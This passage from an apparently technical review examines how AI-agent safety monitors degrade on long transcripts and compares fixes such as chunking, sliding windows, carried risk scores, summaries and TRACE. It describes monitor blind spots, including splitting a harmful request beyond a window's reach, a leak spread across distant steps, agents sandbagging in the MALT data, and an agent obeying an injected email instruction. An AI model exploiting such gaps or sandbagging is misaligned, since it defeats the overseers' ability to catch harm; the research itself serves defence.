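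Adding benign text only before the firewall transcripts was enough to increase misses, which suggests a further problem. Earlier text can change how a model interprets an action, so a harmful command may look routine after hundreds of routine ones. The description of what counts as harm is also 800,000 tokens back by then. Both explanations are guesses, because Martin and Roger did not examine the models' internals.

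### Reminders, repeated checks and fine-tuning

One remedy was to remind the monitor, after every tool call in the transcript, to look for harmful actions. This helped with the obvious commands but not with the firewall transcripts when 300,000 tokens of ordinary work were on either side of the command. A reminder right after a command may give the model a point at which to detect the problem while the command is still close, but that would help little with an action the model doesn't identify as harmful.

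Another remedy was to run the monitor several times during the session, each time on the whole transcript so far. More frequent checks caught more harmful actions because a check came soon after each one. But every check still included the text before the action, so checking more often could not remove that text's effect.

Repeated checks also make the monitor reread earlier text. Ten evenly spaced checks of an 800,000-token session cover 4.4 million tokens, 5.5 times as many as a single check at the end. Prefix caching, in which the server stores its computations for text it has already processed, removes much of the extra cost. Ferrao and Kumar (2026), in *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents*, note that OpenAI charges a tenth to a twentieth of the usual price for cached input on four of its models. At a tenth, the ten checks would cost about 1.45 times as much as one, ignoring the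 monitor's replies. On agent transcripts averaging 12,430 tokens, their 27-billion-parameter monitor checked every action 3.7 times faster with caching than without, and the saving grows with transcript length.

False alarms are harder to deal with because they add up over repeated checks, as they do when a probe scores one input many times. A developer would have to measure them on whole sessions before concluding that repeated checks help overall.

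Martin and Roger also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on monitoring examples of 65,000 tokens. One training set contained real transcripts with synthetic one-line harmful commands, much like the obvious ones in the test. Training on this set made the model much better at detecting the obvious commands, but the change on the firewall transcripts was not statistically significant. The other set consisted of generated logs that involved no agents, such as a company's spending approvals, with a policy on who needed approval for what. Training on these logs helped slightly with the obvious commands but made the model worse on the firewall transcripts. Making the logs more varied didn't help.

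Martin and Roger read the large gain on near-identical cases as evidence that models are "under-elicited" at classifying long inputs, meaning that they have the ability but their usual training and prompts don't bring it out. If this is right, better training should recover many of the misses without a new architecture. The evidence is rather thin because, as Martin and Roger acknowledge, the fine-tuned model may simply have learned to spot out-of-place shell commands. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to remember produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. This support is indirect because OpenAI studied the agent doing the work, and a monitor's job is different.

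### Suspicion scores and the ledger

Longer transcripts could also push a monitor towards false alarms. In the workshop paper *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied a bank-transfer task from SHADE-Arena, a set of tests for agent monitoring. The agent reads a user's emails to work out what she owes her friends, then pays them. The original transcripts typically have 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, and the researchers added email and file searches, which took some past 50,000.

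Each harmful transcript contained one of four violations:

- a payment to an address that didn't match the one requested
- a payment to the wrong person for a named role
- a prohibited sum paid in parts
- spending from a budget the user had ruled out

Removing or reversing the violation gave a benign twin. Seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, rated how suspicious each transcript was from 1 to 5. The main measure was the suspicion gap,

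$$\Delta = \mu_{\text{malicious}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}$$

where each $\mu$ is a mean score. According to the abstract, benign transcripts longer than 30,000 tokens drew more suspicion than malicious ones. The results in the body are less dramatic. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap shrank to about zero above 50,000 tokens, so the monitor could no longer tell the two apart, which is different from ranking them backwards.

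The gap is a poor measure of how readily a monitor flags benign transcripts. If length raised every score by one point, the gap would stay the same, but many more benign transcripts would cross a fixed threshold.

Length doesn't explain all of the failures either. For payments to the wrong person and spending from a forbidden budget, Sonnet 4.5 distinguished harmful transcripts from benign ones poorly at every length. Its instructions probably contributed, since they include the sentence "Actions without explicit authorizations are not suspicious." Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to rate any of the split-payment transcripts shorter than 40,000 tokens, apparently because it took the request as asking for help with money laundering. Its refusal rate fell to 87% for transcripts above 50,000 tokens.

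The amount of filler also varied a lot between violations. In the longest transcripts, it made up 58% of the tokens for mismatched addresses but only 6% for split payments, so a long transcript was not always heavily padded.

Yang and colleagues propose a two-stage monitor. A first model reads the whole transcript and lists the relevant facts without judging them. For a bank transfer, these might include the payments the user asked for and those the agent made. A second model sees only this list and gives the suspicion score. Above 50,000 tokens, the two-stage method widened Sonnet 4.5's gap to more than 1.5 for most of the violations. It improved detection of forbidden-budget spending in all seven models, but Haiku 3.5, the weakest, gained little on the harder cases.

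Neutral wording in the first stage prevented the refusals, but when the second model received a plain list of payments, it sometimes failed to recognize that they formed a prohibited pattern.

The comparison favours the ledger because the researchers wrote a separate first-stage prompt for each of the four violations, telling the model what kind of fact to extract. The ordinary monitor was asked only to look for concerning behaviour. Much of the gain may come from the more specific prompts, and people deploying a monitor wouldn't know in advance which violation to expect. A fairer test would give the ordinary monitor the same four descriptions. The ledger method also still requires the first model to read the full transcript.

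*Back to Basics* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor that keeps more of the original evidence. Software tools first analyse each action's effects and add hints to the transcript. Two short indexes near the end of the prompt point to the important steps, partly to counter models' tendency to overlook material in the middle. The first monitor selects actions, and the second receives the exact tool call and output for each, along with the hints, so it can check the evidence itself. Across six weak monitors, this version was better at ranking harmful transcripts above benign ones than the same design without hints or a monitor that read only the agent's actions. These comparisons don't show how the benefit changes with transcript length.

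### Finding the faulty step

A reviewer who receives a flagged transcript of several hundred steps also needs to know where to look. Research on failed agent runs gives some idea of how hard that is, though the errors in those runs are unintentional. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes DeFA, a system that traces how each step used the results of earlier ones. It then looks for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

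Using the language model GLM-5.2, DeFA identified the exact step that caused the failure in 52.7% of the 184 failed runs in the public Who&When collection. Accuracy was 45.8% for runs of 11 to 32 steps and 17.2% for runs of 33 to 130, and the seven competing methods did worse in both ranges. When DeFA treated each run as one piece instead of several segments, its overall accuracy fell to 44.6%.

Some of the decline with length comes from the task itself, because a longer run has more possible wrong answers. A random guess is right 9% of the time in a run of 11 steps and less than 1% in a run of 130. A score of 17.2% is therefore far above chance, and the drop alone doesn't prove that the model understood long runs less well.

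The Who&When data also have problems. The dataset combines runs by automatically generated teams of agents with runs by hand-built teams. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines the raw records and reports that 45% of the failed runs by hand-built teams ended when a provider's content filter crashed the run. The surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. Correcting one earlier step probably would not have rescued such a run.

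*Who Broke the System?* (2026) also tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Who&When runs grouped by length. There was no clear trend among the automatically generated runs, but the exact step where the error occurred was particularly hard to find in very long hand-built runs. The evidence for a decline therefore comes largely from the hand-built runs, which are the ones with the crashes.

### Monitors that kept their accuracy

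*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) provides the best evidence that length need not hurt performance. Xu asked seven language models to decide whether an online service had leaked one customer's data to another. In each synthetic session, a user asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant states a value. Xu drew the values so that no single transcript contains evidence for or against a leak.

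Xu states the limit as a formula. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks caught and the share of clean sessions passed. For any monitor that sees one transcript, it is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

where $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the probability distributions of clean and leaky transcripts. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Here it is 0, so no monitor can beat a coin toss. The models duly averaged between 49.6% and 50.3% as Xu lengthened the sessions from 2 to 64 turns. That flat line says nothing about resistance to length, because accuracy had nowhere to fall.

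In the informative condition, the monitor received a second run of the same request with the other customer's data changed, and a rule to block the response if the stated value differed between the two runs. Five of the seven models stayed level or improved by up to 9 points as sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns. The other two, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen2.5-72B, lost up to 39 points and ended barely better than chance.

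The average over all seven models declines smoothly, but Xu points out that no individual model follows that curve. Accuracy on short sessions also did not predict which two would fail. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) report a similar effect in *The Illusion of Robustness*, where adding irrelevant text flips individual answers but overall accuracy hides the changes. A developer choosing a monitor therefore has to test that particular model on long inputs.

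### Length, task and instructions

The studies differ in so many ways that their results may not conflict. The table also includes Kramár and colleagues' result for prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Study | Longest inputs | What the model had to do | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and Roger | More than 800,000 tokens | Notice any harmful action in a coding session | Misses rose 2- to 30-fold |
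| Yang and colleagues | More than 50,000 tokens | Rate suspicion under general instructions | Gap shrank to about zero for Sonnet 4.5 |
| Deng and colleagues | 130 steps | Name the step that caused a failure | Accuracy fell from 45.8% to 17.2% |
| Xu | 64 turns | Compare one value in two runs by a stated rule | Two of seven models fell sharply |
| Kramár and colleagues | About 900,000 tokens | Detect requests for help with cyberattacks | Misses fell from 8.6% to 6.1% |

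Length must account for some of the difference, because Xu's 64 synthetic turns are probably thousands of tokens long, well below the range Martin and Roger worked in. But length can't account for all of the difference, since Gemini 2.5 Flash handled 900,000 tokens.

The task seems to matter at least as much. Flash had to find one complete request on one topic, and in two of the three layouts the request was at the very start or end of the prompt, not in the middle, where it is harder to find. Xu's monitors compared a single value. Martin and Roger asked their monitors to look for any of a long list of harms, in sessions where most commands resemble the harmful ones and where whether disabling a firewall is legitimate depends on context.

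Performance also seems to depend on how precisely the instructions name the evidence. In Xu's tests with two runs but no comparison rule, average accuracy fell from 65.8% on single exchanges to 55.9% on 16-turn sessions. With the rule, it fell only from 90.0% to 86.3%. The results with the ledger's tailored prompts and the benefit of reminders for obvious commands are consistent with this.

Specific instructions have limits, however. Two of Xu's models collapsed despite having an exact rule, and reminders did not help with the firewall transcripts. Specific instructions also help only with harms that somebody has thought to describe. None of these studies varied the length and the precision of the instructions separately, with the same models and transcripts, which could show how much each contributes.

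### Newer models and trained monitors

No published test appears to have repeated Martin and Roger's measurements on the models released since May 2026. Long-context ability in general seems to have improved. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.8 nearly doubled its predecessor's score on reasoning that combines several facts from a million tokens of text. That task is closer to monitoring than finding one planted sentence is, but the question still specifies what to look for. Long contexts were also still causing problems in the middle of the year. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that leading open models tended to give uncertain answers too early as their searches grew long.

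OpenAI tested its new whole-transcript monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the internal model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI didn't report transcript lengths or false positive rates, so the test can't be compared with the others. It does argue that evaluations should match the length of real sessions.

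The newest trained monitors don't meet that standard yet. Ferrao and Kumar fine-tuned open models to give a verdict on an agent's transcript without writing out their reasoning. At a false positive rate of 1%, their larger monitor caught 87.4% of harmful transcripts on average across six benchmarks. But its longest training input had 29,696 tokens, and the test suite excludes every transcript over 28,000 tokens, which removes 650 of the 1,500 from SHADE-Arena. In a separate test on agents that cheat at programming problems, Ferrao and Kumar scored about 150 runs longer than any training input, the longest with 111,249 tokens, but their headline results pool these with the shorter runs.

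## Checking a long input in pieces

A developer can cut a long transcript into pieces no longer than the guard's training inputs, check each piece and combine the verdicts. A guard trained on inputs of at most 1,200 tokens then doesn't have to generalize to 100,000. Checking in pieces also limits dilution. But no single check covers the whole transcript, so the guard may miss harm that depends on steps that are far apart.

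### Chunks, windows and turns

The simplest method is to cut the input into separate pieces of $W$ tokens, much as in Chen and colleagues' chunked detection. The checker may miss a harmful instruction that straddles a cut, because each piece contains only part of the instruction and both parts may look harmless.

Overlapping windows reduce this problem. Each window starts $S$ tokens after the previous one, where the stride $S$ is smaller than $W$. Any passage of up to $W - S$ tokens then lies entirely inside at least one window. An input of $L$ tokens needs

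$$\left\lceil \frac{L-W}{S} \right\rceil + 1$$

windows. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives the example of a 10,000-token input with a window of 4,096 tokens and a stride of 2,048. The windows start at tokens 0, 2,048, 4,096 and 6,144, and the fourth reaches the end, so the guard runs four times. Every harmful passage of up to 2,048 tokens appears whole in at least one window.

However, this guard was trained on inputs of at most 1,200 tokens, so a 4,096-token window still makes it extrapolate to longer inputs, which shorter windows could avoid. With 1,200-token windows and a stride of 600 tokens, the same input takes 16 passes, and an 800,000-token coding session takes 1,333.

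Computation grows more slowly than the number of passes. Attention compares each token with the ones before it, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length. Splitting 100,000 tokens into separate chunks of 1,000 cuts the comparisons by a factor of 100, and overlapping the chunks by half roughly doubles the comparisons that remain. The rest of the model's computation depends on the number of tokens processed, which the overlap also roughly doubles. A prompted monitor must also process its instructions again with every piece. Because sliding windows add delay, *HaloGuard 1.0* recommends them mainly for checks that run in the background, not for ones that hold up a reply.

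A third option is to check turn by turn, which avoids cutting a message in half. The input stays short only if the checker sees each turn alone. Many checkers instead judge the latest message in the context of the conversation so far, so the input grows with every turn.

Running such a guard once, at the end, does not replace checking every step. *AgentDoG* compares guards on ATBench, a set of 500 agent transcripts, half of them unsafe. Llama Guard 3 caught 6.8% of the unsafe transcripts, while the smallest AgentDoG model, which was trained to judge whole transcripts, caught 95.6%. Llama Guard 3 raised no false alarms, but it hardly flagged anything. *AgentDoG* attributes such misses to unsafe steps in the middle of a transcript, but also notes that many guards had trained mostly on single prompts and short dialogues. Running Llama Guard 3 on every step would help separate the two explanations.

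### Chunked monitoring of agent transcripts

A small experiment in 2026 tested chunking on MALT, a collection of agent transcripts from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The harmful behaviour to be detected was sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. There were 553 transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens, of which 293 were benign. In most of the others, the agent had sandbagged because its prompt told it to, and the experimenters removed that prompt before monitoring.

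GPT-4.1 mini rated each transcript from 0 to 100, with a threshold of 50, both whole and in chunks of 20 messages. For the chunked version, the transcript's score was its highest chunk score.

Among the cases that the whole-transcript check missed, chunking caught about 93% of those in which the agent left a task partly unsolved, 86% of those in which it pretended to be a weaker model, and 45% of those in which it refused to do the work. Chunking improved detection of sabotage only marginally. Neither method caught any of the 53 transcripts in which the agent reasoned about irrelevant aspects of the task, or any of the 17 in which it gave up early. The whole-transcript check did better than chunking on only one transcript.

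GPT-4.1 mini accepts up to a million tokens, and in OpenAI's tests it found a planted fact anywhere in that range. It still missed sandbagging in much shorter transcripts. The experimenters suspect that splitting transcripts into chunks helped most when the signs of sandbagging were concentrated in a few turns, but they didn't measure this. They also tested only one chunk size and one monitor.

The chunked monitor wrongly flagged none of the 293 benign transcripts. That is a good result given how quickly false alarms add up across chunks, although with this sample size the true false positive rate could still be as high as 1%. If errors on different chunks are independent, a checker that wrongly flags 0.5% of benign chunks would flag $1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 39\%$ of benign transcripts with 100 chunks. Larger chunks reduce that risk but bring back dilution, and at some size they exceed the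 checker's training length, so a developer has to choose the chunk size and the threshold together.

### Harm spread over distant steps

The agent from the earlier example, which is fixing a shop's order form, sets up a nightly job early in a long session. The job uploads a folder called "exports" to a supplier's server. The folder contains only product photos, which the supplier needs. Some 100,000 tokens later, the agent saves the customer table to "exports" while testing a report. Either step could be part of ordinary work, but together they send the shop's customer data to an outside company every night.

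If two steps are 100,000 tokens apart, no 1,200-token window can contain both. Overlapping the windows doesn't help, because a window would have to be longer than 100,000 tokens to contain both steps, and the checker would then be reading long inputs again.

Adding up the chunks' scores instead of taking the highest doesn't solve the problem either. If each of the two steps looks slightly suspicious and scores 0.3, the total is 0.6, but a harmless session with two unrelated uploads can have the same total. The harm depends on the two steps sharing a folder name, which the scores don't record.

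*HaloGuard 1.0* describes attackers who spread a request across an input so that each region looks safe, and presents sliding windows as a defence. This can work if enough of the request falls within one window. The description of the method includes an estimate of the resources it needs but no detection rates, so it doesn't show how often the defence works.

The MALT results suggest that many failures leave evidence in one place, but those agents weren't trying to get past a chunked monitor. An attacker who knows the window length can put the parts of a request too far apart to fit in one window.

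### Carrying a risk score from turn to turn

One reply to the objection is to give the checker a memory. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define the cases in which this should help. Let $g(t_i)$ be the risk score of turn $i$ on its own, and let $G(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$ be a score that also takes the earlier turns into account. A harmful conversation needs memory if

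$$\max_i g(t_i) < \tau \quad\text{but}\quad \max_i G(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}) \ge \theta$$

where $\tau$ and $\theta$ are the two thresholds. Every turn passes when checked alone, but some checker with access to the history would flag the conversation.

After each turn, the guard updates three numbers that track how far the conversation has moved from its opening purpose, how much sensitive information the chatbot has disclosed about each person or organization, and whether the chatbot is refusing less often. A small recurrent network, CRA-Net, combines these with a few simpler features, such as reply length, into a running risk score.

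Mishra and colleagues generated 1,200 conversations of eight user turns each. Half spread an attack over several turns, and the other half were harmless but covered matching topics. The table gives results on 240 test conversations. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful conversation scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the last column, Mishra and colleagues set each threshold to catch 90% of attacks in separate validation data.

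| Method | AUROC | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Highest topic-drift score | 0.553 | 66.7% |
| Sliding window over drift scores | 0.538 | 79.2% |
| Fixed weighted sum of the three numbers | 0.598 | 66.7% |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading the whole conversation | 1.000 | 0.0% |

Two other results make CRA-Net's score less impressive. When Mishra and colleagues left one kind of attack out of training, a CRA-Net variant designed to generalize across kinds of attack averaged an AUROC of only about 0.65 on that kind. CRA-Net did better on 972 three-turn conversations whose attacks people had written, with an AUROC of 0.919, but Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 by reading each conversation whole.

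The comparison is also unfair to sliding windows, because that row uses only the topic-drift number, whereas a real windowed guard would read the text. GPT-4o-mini made no mistakes, so eight turns are evidently too few to show whether a carried score helps when reading everything fails.

Counting disclosures can also mislead. On attacks that gathered scattered facts about a person, the fixed sum had an AUROC of 0.159, far worse than guessing. The harmless conversations were about figures such as Marie Curie and mentioned more people and places than the attacks, which had fictional targets.

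For very long sessions, Mishra and colleagues recommend keeping only the riskiest and most recent entities in memory and letting old disclosures fade. This limits the memory's size but will probably discard steps that look harmless at first. In the shop example, the upload job would get a low risk score when the agent created it and could be gone from memory by the time the customer table reached the folder.

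Carrying a score from turn to turn does not automatically make each check fast. The reference code recomputes the three numbers over the whole conversation, and the time per turn rose from 73 milliseconds at eight turns to 1,743 milliseconds at 128.

### Compressing the transcript first

Another approach is to shorten the transcript until it fits in one check. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) does this by deleting the chatbot's replies and listing the user's messages. This cut test conversations from about 3,100 tokens to about 175, or 285 when the list was written as Python code. Kim fine-tuned three guards on 779 conversations, either in full or in one of three list formats. The table shows their recall on 2,037 multi-turn attacks, averaged over three training runs.

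| Guard | Full conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Python-style list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

Kim's main result is 93.8%, but the table cell to its right casts doubt on it. Qwen3Guard's recall differed by 60 points between bulleted and numbered lists of the same messages. When Kim trained it on all three formats at once, its recall on bulleted lists fell to 31.4%. Such large differences are probably due more to quirks of the training than to how much information the lists preserve.

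The baseline is odd too, since Qwen3Guard's recall on full conversations was 54.9% in all three runs. Kim reports no false positive rate for this benchmark, so the bulleted version may simply flag more conversations, whether or not they are harmful.

Kim acknowledges that deleting the replies can hide a chatbot starting to comply with a harmful request. The problem is much worse for an agent, because deleting its messages also deletes its tool calls. In the shop example, the list would contain the request to fix the order form but neither of the two steps that leak the data.

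A written summary can keep the agent's actions, as in the ledger that Yang and colleagues tested on bank transfers. But it loses whatever the summarizing model classifies as irrelevant, and a model that summarizes the transcript in order has to keep or drop early steps before it processes the later steps that show why they matter. Summarizing the transcript in pieces, to keep each input short, risks missing the same links between early and later steps.

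*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid this loss by compressing the transcript while keeping the original. One model, the Compressor, processes the entire transcript and produces 16 vectors. A second model, the Reader, receives the full transcript followed by these vectors and gives the verdict. The vectors are meant to draw the Reader's attention to evidence scattered across the text. The Reader still has to process every token, up to a limit of 32,000, and TRACE needs about twice as much memory as an ordinary fine-tuned guard.

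Hong and colleagues compared TRACE with MAGE, which carries a written memory of 512 tokens from step to step. They took 200 long cases from the LongSafety benchmark, cut them into paragraphs and put the paragraphs most relevant to the safety problem first. As they extended the text from nothing to more than 8,000 words, TRACE's "safety rate" on the benchmark fell from about 79% to 76%, and MAGE's fell from 78% to 55%. This order is difficult for a running memory, which has to keep the important material through thousands of less relevant words. The test is also weak evidence of how the checkers handle relevant steps that are far apart, because it puts the relevant paragraphs next to each other.

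A second test bears more directly on the objection. Hong and colleagues sorted LongSafety cases into three groups:

- **Sparse:** at most three decisive passages in a longer benign text.
- **Delayed:** an early cue and a consequence at least four turns later.
- **Compositional:** no passage is unsafe alone, but two or more are unsafe together.

They left out cases that fitted more than one group. The table shows the share of unsafe cases each method caught with Qwen3-8B as the base model.

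| Method | Sparse | Delayed | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| MAGE | 50.2% | 35.8% | 33.2% |
| TRACE | 61.3% | 63.1% | 60.6% |

MAGE's running memory seems to help a little when a few passages are decisive, but not when the evidence must be combined from several places. The differences between MAGE and ordinary fine-tuning are within the margins of error, around six points. TRACE's lead over MAGE is much larger and is widest in the two groups that require connecting passages. This supports keeping the whole text available, though the researchers sorted the cases themselves and tested only one base model. Even TRACE missed almost 40% of the unsafe compositional cases.

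A checker can have every step in its input and still fail to connect them. In one case that TRACE judged safe, a user asked an agent to read an email. The email contained an instruction to look up the user's next flight and send the details to another address, and the agent did so. The request, the planted instruction and the leak were all in the Reader's input.

### What each method can lose

The shop example shows how the methods differ.

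| Method | What it can lose | The upload job and the customer table |
|---|---|---|
| Separate chunks | Passages that cross a cut, and links between chunks | Each step looks harmless in its own chunk |
| Overlapping windows | Links longer than a window | Same result, with more computation |
| User messages only | Everything the agent did | Neither step remains |
| Written summary | Details that seemed irrelevant | Detectable if the summary names the folder both times |
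| Running risk score | The facts behind the score | Looks like any two slightly risky steps |
| Running written memory | Early facts dropped to make room | Detectable if the upload job is still in memory |
| Full transcript with TRACE's vectors | Text beyond the 32,000-token limit | Too far apart to fit |

Because the methods lose different information, a developer could combine them, using chunks to find harm that is visible in one place and a summary to find links between chunks. For known kinds of links, ordinary software could keep an exact record of the relevant facts. For example, it might list every folder that uploads to an outside server and attach the list to each chunk, adding perhaps a few dozen tokens. The chunk in which the agent saves the customer table would then be enough to reveal the leak. But someone would have to think of tracking upload folders before the session began.

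## Nesting depth as a limit separate from length

Cutting a transcript into short pieces does not remove nesting, because even a short tool call can contain several levels. Researchers have mostly studied nesting in small transformers trained from scratch on toy tasks, such as matching brackets or evaluating arithmetic, not in safety checkers.

### Bracket languages and stacks

A bracket language, or Dyck language, is the set of strings in which every opening bracket has a closing bracket of the same type and the pairs nest properly. With two types of bracket, "([])" belongs to the language and "([)]" doesn't, although both contain the same four symbols. JSON, program code and nested function calls have this structure.

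If there is only one type of bracket, a counter is enough to check a string. The counter goes up by one at each opening bracket and down by one at each closing bracket, and the string is balanced if the count never falls below zero and ends at zero. With two or more types, the check must also track which types are open and in what order. The standard way to do this is with a stack, a list that changes only at its end. Each opening bracket is added to the end, and each closing bracket must match the last item, which is then removed. After "([]{", the list is "({", so the only bracket that can close next is "}".

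The depth after $i$ symbols is the size of the stack at that point:

$$d_i = (\text{opening brackets so far}) - (\text{closing brackets so far})$$

The nesting depth of the whole string is the largest $d_i$. A string that repeats "()" for a million symbols never puts more than one item on the stack, while a string of 20 symbols can put ten there. With eight types of bracket, a stack of ten items can have $8^{10}$ (about a billion) possible contents. The memory the task needs therefore grows with depth, but a longer string of the same depth needs no larger stack.

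### What a transformer can match in theory

A transformer has no built-in stack. In 2020, Michael Hahn proved two resulting limits, which are summarized in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021). First, a transformer with hard attention, a simplification in which each attention head reads only the token with the highest score, cannot recognize brackets nested to arbitrary depth, even with a single bracket type. Second, in networks with ordinary softmax attention where a small internal change can cause only a proportionally small change in the output, one bracket's influence shrinks as the input grows, even though one wrong bracket makes the whole string invalid.

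Yao and colleagues proved that transformers can handle brackets if the depth never exceeds some fixed number $D$. One of the two networks they designed by hand uses hard attention and has $D+1$ layers. In each of the first $D$ layers, every unmatched bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on the side where its partner should be. If the two form a valid pair, the network marks both as matched, and later layers skip them. In "([])", the first layer matches the square brackets and the second layer matches the round ones. The last layer checks for errors and unmatched brackets.

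The other network needs only two layers, whatever the value of $D$. Its first layer counts each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1 and averages these values over the text so far, which gives $d_i/i$. It then converts this average into a code for the depth $d_i$. In the second layer, each token attends to the most recent opening bracket with the same depth code. That bracket is the top of the stack, so it determines which closing bracket can come next.

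This design must distinguish neighbouring depths, which gets harder as $D$ grows. The codes for equal depths have a similarity of 1, while for different depths the proof guarantees only that the similarity is below $1 - \frac{1}{10D^2}$. The guaranteed gap is 0.001 for ten levels and 0.00001 for a hundred. The code also depends on $D$, so a network built for ten levels isn't designed to handle twenty. Trained networks may resemble this design. Yao and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Ebrahimi and colleagues in which the second layer of a two-layer transformer often attended to the top of the stack, but less consistently on deeper inputs.

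Both designs show only that suitable weights exist. Whether training finds them is a question for experiments.

### Conflicting results from 2020 and 2021

Early experiments compared transformers with LSTMs, the most common recurrent networks at the time. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, trained both on bracket strings of up to 50 symbols, nested at most ten levels deep. On strings of 102 to 150 symbols with the same depth limit and two bracket types, the LSTM was right 96% of the time and the transformer 36%.

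They also trained models on depths of up to 15 and tested them on deeper strings, keeping all lengths between 2 and 100. The transformer and the LSTM both got gradually worse with depth, but the transformer did better than the LSTM, which had done better on length.

A year later, Yao and colleagues found almost the opposite for length. They tested two-layer transformers on strings longer than those in training, using combinations of 2 to 128 bracket types and 3 to 15 levels of nesting. The transformers got more than 94% of closing brackets right for every combination tested. The LSTM fell below 80% on the hardest combinations.

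Yao and colleagues' success on longer strings doesn't contradict the decline that Bhattamishra and colleagues saw on deeper ones, because Yao and colleagues kept the depth within the training range throughout. Other differences also help reconcile the two results. Yao and colleagues represented position as a single number that increases steadily, and their transformers also failed on longer strings when they used the usual encodings of the time. They limited both models to small internal vectors, which hurts an LSTM more because it must hold the whole stack in one vector. They also scored each closing bracket separately, whereas Bhattamishra and colleagues counted a string as correct only if every prediction in it was right.

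### Separating depth from length

A fair test has to vary depth and length separately. In *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks*, Zhiyuan He (2026) trained a small GPT-2 model to evaluate Boolean expressions such as "(1 AND 0) OR 1". Length is the number of operators in the expression, and depth is the number of operators in the longest chain where each depends on the result of the one before. The training expressions had at most five operators, and therefore a depth of at most five.

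Across the longer test expressions, accuracy had an average correlation of −0.92 with depth and −0.21 with length. The paper concludes that depth is a far greater challenge than length, but the underlying accuracies are less clear-cut. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Depth | 5 operators | 6 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 86% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| 5 | 98% | 82% | 57% | 62% | 56% |
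| 6 | – | 64% | 54% | 54% | 58% |
| 7 | – | – | 48% | 51% | 52% |

At depth 5, which the training data covered, accuracy fell from 98% to 57% when expressions grew from five operators to seven, a severe failure of length generalization. The published correlations don't reflect this drop because they leave out the five-operator column. Including it would make the correlation with length about −0.60 at depth 4 and −0.50 at depth 5, instead of −0.31 and −0.18. At depth 6, accuracy is so close to guessing that extra length can barely lower it, which also pulls the average correlation towards zero. Each correlation with depth rests on only three or four points. The data do show that depth reduces accuracy at any given length, but they don't show that length is harmless.

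*On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (Wei, 2026) shows much more clearly that a model can generalize to longer inputs without generalizing to deeper nesting. A two-layer transformer with 166,000 parameters was trained to decide whether strings of at most 12 tokens were valid arithmetic expressions. Most valid expressions in the training data were flat, and few had two or more levels of brackets. The model then classified flat expressions of 1,000 tokens perfectly, about 80 times the training length, but it got the five-token expression "((id))" wrong every time ("id" stands for any variable).

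In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) lengthened the text before a prediction either by adding completed pairs of brackets, which leaves the nesting depth unchanged, or by opening new brackets without closing them. The correct next-token probabilities were identical in all cases. A small transformer's error stayed low as completed pairs were added but rose with the number of open brackets. Putting other text before the open brackets, even ungrammatical text, made little difference to the error.

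Schulz and colleagues also gave ten arithmetic problems to GPT-5.1 Instant, an OpenAI model from 2025. It solved all five long flat problems but only two of the five with seven levels of nesting, although the flat ones had more terms. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, solved all ten in three to four minutes each. Ten problems are too few for a precise measurement, and they note that the Thinking model may have used a calculator. Still, the difference between the two versions suggests that nesting is mainly a problem for models that have to answer at once, as most guard models do.

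The best-controlled experiment is in an appendix to *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Each input is a "plan" made of 48 subgoals, each written as a pair of brackets of one of eight types. Every plan has 194 tokens, whether its subgoals are nested two levels deep or 30. At each closing bracket, the model must predict which type of subgoal is ending, and the plan counts as solved only if all 48 predictions are correct. Models that solved at least 90% of plans at every depth in their training data solved at most 4% of plans beyond a certain depth, even though those plans were no longer.

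That scoring may exaggerate the drop. If errors on different brackets were independent, a 1.4% error rate per bracket would halve the share of plans solved. A model that solves 4% of plans could still get more than 90% of brackets right, with most of its mistakes at the deepest levels.

### Number of layers or training depth

He attributes the failures to the fixed number of layers. If each layer resolves one level of nesting, a model with $L$ layers can't resolve more than $L$ levels.

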